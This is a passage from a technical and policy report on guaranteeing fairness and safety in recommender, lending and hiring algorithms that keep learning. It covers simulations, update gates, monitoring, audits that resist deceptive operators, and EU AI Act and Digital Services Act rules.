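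Zhou and colleagues illustrate equal impact with a simulation of mortgage lending. They created 1,000 households, of which about 84% were white, 12% Black and 4% Asian. For each year from 2002 to 2020, they drew each household's income from that year's US census figures for its race. A mortgage was worth 3.5 times the household's income, at 2.16% interest. Households that could not cover the interest and $10,000 of living costs always defaulted. Among the others, those with more of their income left after these costs were more likely to repay.

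Every household got a mortgage in the first two years. After that, the lender refitted a scorecard each year using each household's average default rate so far and whether its income was above $15,000. In five trials, each with new households, the average default rates of all three races fell to a similar level. Zhou and colleagues conclude that equal impact is possible while treating people with similar incomes equally.

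Converging curves over nineteen yearly steps do not prove that the limits exist or are equal. One reason is that the curves show running averages, which flatten over time whatever the households do. For a household with a mortgage every year, the last result makes up only a nineteenth of the average. Suppose one group has a default rate of 20% in the first year and 2% in every later year, while another has a steady 3%. After nineteen years, the curves nearly meet, with running averages of 2.9% and 3.0%. But the long-run averages are 2% and 3%, so the second group's long-run default rate is 50% higher.

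Every trial also began with mortgages for everyone, so the trials could not show whether the result depended on the starting conditions. Fioravanti and colleagues found their problem only because they varied those conditions. The simulation draws incomes afresh each year, so a household's past affects its future far less than it would in reality, where a family that is poor one year is usually still poor the next.

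A more serious problem is that only households with a mortgage can default, so equal default rates can hide unequal access. Zhou and colleagues print an example of a scorecard:

score = 5.77 (if income is above $15,000) − 8.17 × average default rate

The lender approves scores above 0.4. A household on $15,000 or less scores at most zero, so it gets no mortgage however good its record. A household that defaulted in both of the first two years has an average default rate of 1. Even if its income later rises, it scores 5.77 − 8.17 = −2.40. The lender refuses it, and without a mortgage it cannot improve its record. If the scorecard stayed the same, defaults in the first two years would exclude the household permanently. Equal impact rules out this dependence on the start. Excluding the household would also make the default rate among the remaining borrowers look better.

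### Estimating the contraction factor

A guarantee needs evidence about the loop itself, such as its contraction factor, C. *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that estimates this factor by simulation. An evaluator assembles the loop from software components: a target, a controller, groups of users with stated response probabilities, a filter and a delay. One function runs the loop many times with different targets and probabilities and returns an estimate of C. Another estimates the distribution of outputs after many steps from each of several starting values, so that the evaluator can see whether they all lead to the same distribution.

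The toolkit can also connect two algorithms, such as one that sets incentives for drivers and another for passengers. A hiring platform with separate algorithms for employers and applicants has the same structure. *Unique Ergodicity in the Interconnections of Ensembles with Applications to Two-Sided Markets* (2021) extends the theory to such markets, again on condition that people's responses contract and that no response has a probability of zero. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles in the Presence of Non-linear Filters* (Kungurtsev, 2021) extends the theory to a wider range of filters and controllers.

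A simulated estimate is weaker than a proof, because the condition has to hold for every pair of states and a simulation tests only some of them. If one pair in a hundred violates it, a simulation of 100 random pairs has a 37% chance of missing all the violations (0.99¹⁰⁰). Nazarov and colleagues name scale as the toolkit's main limitation. The methods with a known error bound can handle neural networks with widths and depths in the hundreds. A large platform's ranking model is probably too big for them, and the methods that handle networks of any size have no known error bound.

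Oddly, one of the toolkit's worked examples uses a controller with integral action. If two copies of that loop differ only in their accumulated error and then receive the same errors, the gap between their accumulated errors never shrinks. The factor for that pair is 1, so the condition fails. An evaluator who varied the target and the users' probabilities but always started the accumulated error at zero would miss this failure.

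The size of the factor also determines how soon the guarantee becomes useful. If each weekly update multiplies the gap between two histories by 0.71, less than 1% of the gap remains after 14 weeks. If the factor is 0.99, reaching that level takes 459 weeks, or almost nine years. Both loops are ergodic, but the second would still have 59% of its initial gap when a one-year certificate expired.

### Users who talk, stop applying or leave

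The model assumes that the algorithm broadcasts the same output to all users and that users don't respond to one another. Neither assumption holds for a social media feed, which shows each person something different and consists largely of what other people post. Applicants also swap advice on how to get past screening software. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore let each user's state depend on other users' behaviour as well as on the recommendations.

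Guarantees for connected users exist, but they depend on an assumed equation for how people influence each other. In Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, users' opinions shift towards those of their neighbours and towards what the platform recommends, while their inner beliefs hold them back. Without the recommender's influence, opinions settle. The platform earns a reward for recommendations that match users' opinions, which stands for engagement. It pays penalties for extreme opinions (P), for moving people from where they would otherwise have settled (D), for strong or frequent recommendations (X) and for recommendations far from a user's current view (C). If each weight is the same for all users and topics, and E is the weight on engagement, the problem is well behaved when

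D + P + C > (E + 2C)² / (4(X + C))

With all four penalties at 1, the left side is 3. An engagement weight of 2 makes the right side 2, which meets the condition, but a weight of 4 raises the right side to 4.5. An operator could therefore break the condition by changing only this weight. The recommendations that score best on the platform's measure may then push opinions further and further out, or there may be no best policy. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) cites another design, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, that learns from clicks as it runs and has a stability guarantee, again for one model of opinion change.

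The second assumption is that the evaluator knows how likely each response is. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary records cannot supply these probabilities for lending. A credit dataset comes from one acceptance rule, so it cannot show how people would respond to another. Testing harmful rules on real borrowers would be unethical and could break fair-lending law. If a group stops applying, it produces no more data, so two lending policies could look identical in the records but have different effects on the people who left.

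Palit and colleagues built a simulator in which people's decision to apply for a loan depends on past approvals, so the set of applicants keeps changing. When the lender had to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed for equal average wealth instead, nearly everyone got a loan. The researchers chose the rule for how refusals discourage people, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the simulation shows how a lender can meet a fairness rule for those who apply while other people stop applying and no longer appear in its data.

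Such departures undermine the third assumption, that the population is fixed, with the same users following the same rules forever. On a real platform, teenagers grow up, new users arrive and the operator edits the ranking. Each change can shift the long-run average that the loop approaches. If the loop takes three years to get close to that average and the operator changes the ranking every month, it may never get close.

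### Harm on the way to the average

Even if every assumption held, harm that eventually stops would not affect a long-run average. If a feed shows a thirteen-year-old self-harm videos every day for two years and then never again, the long-run average is zero. Equal impact would also hold if every user was shown such videos equally often.

Timing matters in hiring too. One applicant might make a weekly shortlist every second week, while another misses it for five years and then makes it every week for the next five. If these patterns repeat, both have a long-run average of one half, but the second applicant may have left the profession by year three.

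*Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) distinguishes between judging fairness only at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, and at chosen moments. Judging at every step is the strictest. De Pasquale and colleagues argue for judging recommenders over a longer period and balancing fairness against engagement, because enforcing fairness at every step can greatly reduce engagement. Judging over a longer period is reasonable for creators' exposure, since a platform can make up for low exposure one day with more exposure later. It does not suit a limit on self-harm content, because showing less of it later does not undo the harm already done.

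Some methods give guarantees for a finite period instead. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes "fairness shields", which override some of an algorithm's decisions, interfering as little as possible, so that the disparity between two groups is within a limit at the end of a set period. A periodic version applies the limit at the end of every period. For a résumé ranker, the period could be a week, and that guarantee would be much closer than a long-run one to the claim that women's impact ratio will stay at or above 0.8 all year. But calculating when to override requires the distribution of incoming cases, and at Jobindex the mix of candidates seems to have changed even though the algorithm did not.

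## Checking updates and auditing operators who may change the model

A certifier who cannot prove that a loop will stay safe can still check each change to the model before it reaches users. With an update gate, the operator trains a candidate model, tests it on data held out from training, and releases it only if the test shows with high confidence that it meets the safety limit. Otherwise the old model stays in place.

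### Seldonian tests

Gates of this kind go back to the Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues (2019). The user writes a function g that is above zero whenever the model behaves unacceptably, and picks δ, the acceptable chance of error. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that the user only has to recognise bad behaviour and needn't know which models would cause it.

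*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. The candidate passes if this bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which may only mean that there was too little data.

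For the résumé ranker with a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, g could be 0.8 × men's selection rate − women's selection rate. If a candidate ranker selects 30% of the men and 26% of the women in the held-out data, its impact ratio is 0.87 and g is 0.24 − 0.26 = −0.02. Whether the ranker passes depends on how many applicants the operator has held out.

| Held-out applicants of each sex | Estimate of g | 95% upper bound on g | Result |
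| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | −0.02 | 0.046 | Keep the old ranker |
| 1,000 | −0.02 | 0.010 | Keep the old ranker |
| 2,500 | −0.02 | −0.001 | Release the candidate |

The candidate needs about 2,200 applicants of each sex to pass. If 200 of each apply every week, a single update needs eleven weeks of applications, even though this candidate is well within the limit. The 5% chance of error also applies to each update separately. To keep the total chance of error over 52 updates below 5%, the operator could allow each update a chance of about 0.1%, but every test would then need about 7,900 applicants of each sex.

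Keeping the old model isn't necessarily safe either, because blocking an update doesn't prevent changes in the applicants, such as those that probably moved the impact ratio at Jobindex.

### When data from the old model mislead

Held-out data come from people who were using the old model. In the dieting feed's second month, for example, the prediction is 2 and teenagers watch 3 clips a day. Retraining produces a candidate with a prediction of 3. The held-out logs average 3 clips a day, below the limit of 3.2, so a gate that checked those logs would release the candidate. Teenagers would then watch 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 clips a day. Adding more held-out viewers would not help, because they would also have been watching the old feed.

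The résumé ranker is less exposed to this problem, since the operator can run the candidate model on old applications and count whom it selects. But the count doesn't measure how selection affects people later. For example, a bank that equalises approval rates across groups may lend to people who then default and end up with worse credit records. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) argues that foreseeing the impact of a fairness rule requires a careful model of such delayed outcomes.

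*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) extends the Seldonian test to delayed outcomes, using historical data instead of a model of how predictions affect people. This is an advance, but as with replaying old logs, the data contain no evidence about decisions that nobody made.

### Loosening a threshold in small steps

A check on model updates can account for how people react to them if each update is small. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for doing this in systems with a single adjustable threshold.

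Imagine a lender that automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is below a cutoff and sends everyone else to a human reviewer. It wants no more than 5% of applicants to get automatic approval and then default. It starts with a setting that cannot cause this harm, by approving nobody automatically. In each round it raises the cutoff only as far as this rule allows:

measured loss + sampling margin + τ × size of the step ≤ limit

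The measured loss is the share of current applicants whom the new cutoff would approve and who default. The last term is a safety allowance for how applicants will react to the change.

Suppose the sampling margin is 2 percentage points and τ is 0.2. A cutoff of 10% has a measured loss of 1%, so the total is 1 + 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 5, which is just acceptable. A cutoff of 15% has a measured loss of 2%, so moving straight there gives 2 + 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 7, which is too much. But after a round at 10%, the lender has data on how applicants reacted to that cutoff. If the measured loss at 15% is still 2%, the remaining step of 5 points gives 2 + 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 5, which is acceptable.

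Li and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, every threshold released along the way keeps the true loss within the limit, and the final threshold is not much stricter than necessary. This is close to what a certifier wants, since the limit holds for every released threshold, not just the last.

The proof assumes that some setting has zero loss and that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The second assumption suits a ceiling on harmful content but not an impact ratio, which can rise or fall when a cutoff is raised. The proof also requires τ to be at least as large as people's true sensitivity. The researchers suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field, but a certificate's "90% confidence" doesn't account for the chance that τ is too low, so the certificate could depend on a guess.

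The researchers tested the method on a public credit dataset, with simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that would get them approved. Because they wrote this rule, they could check that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. The method kept the risk below its limit when τ was above 1.38, and for some lower values of τ. The dataset recorded everyone's outcome, so the test avoided selective labels. The method may also return only the starting setting, in which case the lender never automates anything.

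### Prediction sets at equilibrium

In conformal prediction, the model gives a set of possible answers, such as "will repay" or "will repay or default", rather than a single prediction. An evaluator uses held-out cases to make the sets just large enough to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, but it holds only if new cases come from the same process as the held-out ones, and feedback changes that process.

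*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examines whether the coverage guarantee can hold once retraining has reached performative stability. This depends on L, an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit. If L is 1 or more, no finite-sample method can guarantee both the stated coverage and informative sets in every environment.

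The proof compares two worlds. In one, the share of people who click is always one percentage point above the model's prediction, and in the other it is one point below. If the model predicts 50%, the true shares are 51% and 49%, which are too close to distinguish with a small sample. But retraining moves the prediction toward the observed share, so it eventually rises to 99% in the first world and falls to 1% in the second. A larger sample would reveal this gap, but not a sufficiently smaller one.

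If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but needs about 1 / (1 − L)² times as much data as it would without feedback. If 1,000 cases would be enough without feedback, an evaluator needs roughly 4,000 when L is 0.5, 11,000 when it is 0.7 and 100,000 when it is 0.9. A model that is close to the stable one but not identical loses a little coverage, at most L times the distance between the two. With an L of 0.5 and a distance of 0.04, coverage of 90% could fall to 88%.

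In the lending example, L is the effect of getting a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the density of applicants near the cutoff. A lender could estimate both quantities, but nobody has a comparable formula for a feed.

Coverage also does not ensure safety. The dieting feed stuck at its ceiling of ten clips a day could have valid prediction sets, all containing the number ten. The guarantee applies only at the stable point, not during the months before the system reaches it, and the 90% is only an average over all users.

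### Approving updates in advance

Thorough audits can take months, so an operator that retrains every week will have replaced the model long before the auditor reports. One solution is to keep the model's answers unchanged on the cases that the auditor examined. But the auditor may need to examine so many cases that their answers practically determine the whole model, which leaves the operator unable to improve it.

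*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) requires updates to preserve only the audited property, which is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' selection rates. The operator gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and discloses the class of models from which it will choose the next one. The auditor then searches that class for models with the same statistical parity as the current model, to within a tolerance ε. These models form the prospect class. Weak auditing finds one of them, and strong auditing finds all of them. An operator with the complete list could switch between the models on it without a new audit.

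For weak auditing with a list of M possible models, their bound on the number of labelled decisions is of the order of

(18 / ε²) × ln(8M / δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this gives about 86,000 decisions for 1,000 models and 136,000 for a million. A longer list therefore requires relatively little extra data, while halving the tolerance quadruples the amount needed. These are worst-case figures, and measuring the parity of one known model to within five percentage points takes only about 650 people in each group if selection rates are around 30%.

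Most real model classes are infinite, because their parameters can take any value. Auditing such a class depends on how many different patterns of discrimination it can produce, which Ajarra and Basu measure with what they call the SP dimension. A straight line can divide three points in a plane into selected and rejected in eight ways, but by their count only five of these differ in how they treat the two groups. Weak auditing is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn, so an auditor can check parity without reconstructing the model.

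In the experiments, the operator replaced a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in estimated parity was 2.3 percentage points on data about criminal defendants and 0.8 points on data about students.

An auditor who uses this theory has to choose carefully which property to check. If an update changes a model's selection rates from 30% of men and 24% of women to 10% and 4%, the parity gap stays at six points, but the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which badly breaks a safety claim based on that ratio. The theory also assumes that the sample represents a fixed population, so an auditor can use it to show that an update would be harmless for last month's applicants, but not for applicants who change their behaviour in response to the new model.

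### Monitoring without constant false alarms

Every method so far depends on assumptions about people who have not yet reacted to the system, so an evaluator also has to monitor it after release. If the evaluator runs a statistical test every week, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%, even if the ranker is always exactly at the limit.

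If the evaluator lowered each test's false-alarm rate to 0.1%, then with 200 men and 200 women a week, the test would detect a ranker with an impact ratio of 0.7 in only about 1% of weeks.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, instead accumulate evidence over time by imagining a gambler who bets that the system is unfair. Their basic version tests whether two groups have equal rates, but the same idea works for an impact ratio of 0.8. The gambler starts with $1. For each pair of applicants, one man and one woman, the gambler's money is multiplied by

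1 + 0.1 × (0.8M − W)

where M is 1 if the ranker selects the man and W is 1 if it selects the woman (otherwise they are 0). The money grows by 8% if the ranker selects only the man, and shrinks by 2% if it selects both and by 10% if it selects only the woman.

As long as the true ratio is 0.8 or more, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who raises the alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, however often they look. This holds even if the operator retrains every week, provided that every weekly model meets the limit. The test fits the strict reading of the safety claim, which requires all 52 models to meet the limit.

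The drawback is delay. If the ranker selects 30% of men and 21% of women, a ratio of 0.7, the gambler typically needs about 2,000 pairs, or ten weeks of applications, to reach $20. A year without an alarm is better evidence than a month without one, but the absence of an alarm alone doesn't prove that the ranker is within the limit.

The delay is far worse if the system is safe at first, because the gambler loses nearly everything before the trouble starts. After 26 weeks at a ratio of 0.9, the $1 has typically shrunk to a few billionths of a cent. One remedy is to divide the dollar among 52 gamblers, who start in successive weeks, and raise the alarm when their combined money reaches $20. The false-alarm guarantee still holds. These are the approximate delays at the gamblers' average rates of growth:

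| When the ratio falls to 0.7 | One gambler | A new gambler each week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10 weeks | 19 weeks |
| After 26 weeks at 0.9 | 93 weeks | 18 weeks |

Even the better design would not detect a July breach until November. It would detect larger breaches sooner, and a fall to 0.5 in less than five weeks. Chugg and colleagues also adjust the size of the bets as results come in, which reduces the losses during good periods. But current methods are still slow to detect late shifts. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports that the median delay of one monitor grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations.

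Watching many groups at once also slows detection. An evaluator could run one gambler for each of 100 occupations and raise the alarm when their average wealth reaches $20. If only one occupation has a problem, its gambler has to reach about $2,000, which takes two and a half times as long as reaching $20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) notes that researchers lacked explicit bounds on how long such combined tests take on average. A certifier would need those bounds to promise that a breach will be detected within, say, a month.

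Monitoring can track either harm or the data that go into the model. Input data are available immediately, but many changes in them are harmless. *WATCH* (2025) gives the example of a medical tool whose patients become slightly younger, which may not matter, or much older, which may matter a great deal. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks the risk itself, and cites the view that a working model will change the world and therefore its own data. For example, if a feed led teenagers from dieting clips to cookery, the change in their behaviour would set off an input alarm even though it was beneficial.

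Monitoring harm avoids such alarms but requires waiting for outcomes, which in hiring can take months. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tries to detect harmful shifts sooner while still controlling false alarms. But no statistical method can speed up a supervisor's first review, so a hiring monitor will usually have to track selection rates and use job performance as a later check.

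### Operators who answer auditors differently

The checks so far assume an honest operator. A dishonest one can hide changes from random checks by making them rare. If it alters 1% of decisions, 300 random queries have about a 5% chance of missing every altered one (0.99³⁰⁰). With 600 queries, that chance falls to about 0.2%. But more queries don't help if the operator recognises the auditor and answers from a different model, because the auditor is then testing only that model.

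At least one company has reportedly changed what regulators would find when checking its platform. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, even though Meta had not systematically filtered them out.

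An operator may need to change very few answers to fake a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, half about each group, and the gap in selection rates is one percentage point over the limit. Godinot and colleagues show that the operator has to change only two answers, since each one moves a group's rate by half a point.

One defence is for the auditor to know some of the right answers already. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor who has labelled cases and becomes suspicious if the operator's answers contain too many errors. They prove that this knowledge has to be private, because an operator who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. A public benchmark therefore gives no protection against a determined operator.

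Private data help to a limited extent. The researchers simulated audits with American employment data and photographs of celebrities, and found that an operator could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points before its errors exposed it. When they increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the amount that the operator could hide fell to zero for the task of recognising a smile, but not in the other cases they showed.

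An audit can detect a dishonest operator more easily when the task is predictable. Almost any decent model can recognise a smile, so an unusual number of errors stands out. Honest operators' models differ much more in their predictions of who has a job, which makes a dishonest operator's model harder to spot. Hiring is probably even harder to audit, because people disagree about who should be shortlisted.

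The most effective ways of cheating in these experiments were standard methods for making a model fairer, which the operator applied only to the auditor's cases. An operator that can cheat like this could often have used the same methods on its real users, with some loss of accuracy.

### Hiding the questions

Another defence is to hide which answers the auditor checks. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the two sides agree on a large set of candidate cases and the operator commits to an answer for each. The auditor then picks a random subset and looks up the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone read a database entry without revealing which one. The auditor learns only the chosen answers, which protects the operator's trade secrets. The method takes little computation, with a lookup in a one-gigabyte database taking about an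 eighth of a second.

The auditor also plants canaries, which are cases whose true answers the auditor already has, for example from the service that ordinary customers use. If the operator changes its answer to a canary, the auditor can detect the change. On the data about criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute, an operator trying to hide half of its disparity had to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in the concealed one. With 50 canaries, the calculated chance of catching the operator was 68% in the ordinary audit and 90% in the concealed one.

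That improvement probably overstates how well the protocol works. The figure of 156 assumes a cautious operator that removes the entire disparity from the candidate set. An operator that removed half would need 78 changes and would have a roughly even chance of passing the fairness test. That is the same proportion of answers as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries would again catch it about 68% of the time. By a standard approximation, about 94 changes would raise its chance of passing to 80% and its chance of being caught to about 75%.

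Small groups weaken the method further. In a test on hate-speech detection, 50 canaries caught the cheating less than 3% of the time. The smaller language group made up 8% of cases in that test, and the disparity was under one point.

Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the operator still knows the candidate set and could prepare special answers for every case in it. The encryption stops the operator from tailoring its answers to the chosen cases, but only the canaries connect those answers to what ordinary users get. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore gain more from extra canaries than from better encryption.

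The auditor may be dishonest too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an operator that passes its audit by colluding with one of several auditors. Cryptographic proofs can show that an auditor calculated correctly, but not that the auditor entered the model's real answers. The proposed system, AUDITOPUS, compares each auditor's new reports with the same auditor's earlier ones, so an honest auditor isn't suspected merely because its results differ from the others'.

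### Changing the model after the audit

An operator can also answer every question truthfully and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much harm this could do if the operator had to keep its answers only on the cases the auditor had seen. The gap in selection rates can grow by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the operator reversed them, B is the number of cases in the audit, and s is the size of the larger group.

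If a ranker selects 30% of 1,000 men and 27% of 1,000 women, the operator could widen the gap by selecting the 700 rejected men and rejecting the 270 selected women, a total of N = 970 changes. With an audit of 300 cases, the gap can grow by at least (970 − 300) / 1,000 = 0.67, from 3 percentage points to 70. The auditor would have to examine 970 cases, almost half of the total, to reduce this bound to zero.

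No company would select nearly all men and reject most women, because anyone would notice. The bound also assumes a model flexible enough to memorise each person's result. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary models, the gap grew by less than the bound, though larger audits still didn't eliminate the problem. The result matters mainly because it shows how little a single audit constrains later behaviour. An operator who promises to keep the audited answers unchanged can still change almost any other answer.

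Continuous monitoring helps here if the data come from real users. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 protocol by Franzese and colleagues that uses cryptographic proofs to verify fairness on the data a system receives while in use, without revealing the model. Such methods usually need the operator's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing power.

A check that takes less work is to submit the same case twice, once as the auditor and once through an ordinary user's account. If the model shown to the auditor disagrees with the one users get on 10% of cases, submitting 29 cases this way gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If the model is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same case, one mismatch would prove that the operator was cheating. If the model adapts, the operator can say that it changed between the two queries, which may be true. The auditor can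 rule out this explanation by sending both copies at almost the same moment, or by requiring a tamper-proof record of which version of the model produced each answer. In a personalised feed, the two accounts also need identical histories, and the operator may recognise a copied history.

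## What existing rules require of systems that keep learning

An operator has to keep such a record or give an auditor access only if a law or contract requires it. Existing laws differ in what has to be assessed, who assesses it, how often, and what happens when the model changes. The European Union's AI Act covers hiring tools, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the feeds of the largest platforms. In the United States, New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, and rejected applicants can sue for discrimination. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving software that will change after release, though it regulates neither feeds nor hiring.

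| Rule | What is assessed | By whom | How often | When the model changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for hiring tools | Compliance with duties on data, accuracy, human oversight and so on | The company that makes the tool | Once, before release | A planned change needs no new assessment |
| Digital Services Act | Risks to users and society, and the measures against them | The platform, then an auditor it pays | Every year | The platform reassesses early only if a new feature is likely to have a critical impact |
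| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and race | An independent auditor | Every year | Nothing until the next audit |
| US discrimination lawsuits | Whether past decisions unlawfully harmed a protected group | A court | When somebody sues | The court still looks at the versions that made the decisions |
| FDA change plans, for medical software | The planned changes and the tests they must pass | The FDA | Once, before release | A planned change that passes its tests can go ahead |

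None of the rules for feeds and hiring tools sets a numerical limit on harm, so a company can comply with them without making a safety claim that could turn out to be false.

### Hiring tools under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. A tool that does only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, as nearly every résumé ranker does. Social media feeds are not on the list, although the European Parliament voted in 2023 to add the recommender systems of the largest platforms.

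Article 15(4) is the Act's most direct rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. It applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them to make such loops as unlikely as possible. They must also take appropriate measures against any such loops. The text is available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

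This rule covers the weekly résumé ranker but probably not the pymetrics models, which stayed fixed until a client ordered new ones. A fixed model can still be part of a slow loop, as we saw. A more general duty in the same paragraph does apply to fixed models, because it requires systems to be resilient to errors that arise from their interaction with people. But it only requires them to be "as resilient as possible", which gives an assessor nothing to measure against.

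The word "biased" is also hard to apply, because the article doesn't specify whether to compare a tool's selections with past recruiters' choices or with the pool of applicants. Deliberate exploration should count as a measure against harmful loops, but the article doesn't mention it.

Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If a tool has stopped accepting one group, the provider could unknowingly declare too high a figure, because the tool's own data would not reveal the error, as in the simulation by Chien and colleagues. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal shortcomings in Article 15 and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, a slow fall in women's impact ratio might not count as a failure of robustness if the provider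 measures performance by how often recruiters accept the tool's suggestions.

Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance. It reviews its quality management, technical documentation and design process, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity. No outside body has to examine the tool before it goes on sale, although a national regulator can investigate it later. One practical argument for self-assessment is that few outsiders have the skills or access to assess thousands of hiring tools. But it leaves the provider to decide whether its own evidence is good enough for its product to be sold.

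### Changes that the provider planned

Under the AI Act, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, which defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

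Suppose the résumé ranker's provider states in its first assessment that it will retrain the model every week and release a new version only if women's impact ratio on recent applications is at least 0.85. An update that passes this test needs no new assessment. If the provider releases a version with a ratio of 0.78, it cannot rely on the exemption, because its first assessment provided for the retraining but not for a ratio that low.

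A less careful provider might write only that "the model will continue to learn from recruiters' decisions", then argue that it had foreseen either result. This argument ought to fail, because Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means for keeping the system compliant. But nobody outside the company has to read that description before release. The exemption could therefore encourage good planning or excuse almost any update, depending on how strictly regulators enforce its conditions.

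The exemption also covers only changes to the system. If the drift in women's impact ratio at Jobindex had been downward, it would not have triggered a new assessment, because the candidates had changed, not the system.

The Act relies on monitoring after release to catch such changes. Recital 155, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, describes monitoring as key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore have to be reported, but someone has to notice it first. Employers must keep the tool's logs for at least six months. In the previous section's monitoring example, detecting a fall in the impact ratio to 0.7 took about 18 weeks, so an employer that kept logs for only the minimum period would have about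 eight weeks of them from before the fall.

Monitoring for racial bias also requires data on race, which EU privacy law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed this restriction in July 2026. Employers that use high-risk systems, and not only the providers, may now process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes one obstacle to calculating impact ratios, although applicants may still decline to state their race.

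### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

As of December 2026, providers of hiring tools on the high-risk list do not yet have these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus moved the duties' start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists employment screening among the systems that the delay covers. Privacy and discrimination law already apply to these tools, but neither requires an assessment of feedback loops before release.

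Article 111 generally exempts private companies' high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that releases a ranker in November 2027 and retrains it every week could argue that changing its parameters does not change its design. If regulators accepted this, the ranker would still be exempt two years later, when it might behave very differently from the version first released.

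The main reason for the delay was missing technical standards. The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that their preparation was late, and so were the national bodies that oversee assessments. A harmonised standard turns a legal duty into technical steps, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. This presumption applies only once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. If the standards bodies don't deliver the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead.

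The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards on risk management, data, bias, accuracy and robustness. Their first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was prEN 18286, on quality management. A quality management standard can require a company to have a procedure for checking updates, but it does not set a minimum impact ratio. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for which companies can already get certificates. A certificate is evidence that a company manages its AI systems in an organised way, but the company's feed may still be harmful.

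### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The strictest parts of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which can include testing and adapting their algorithms.

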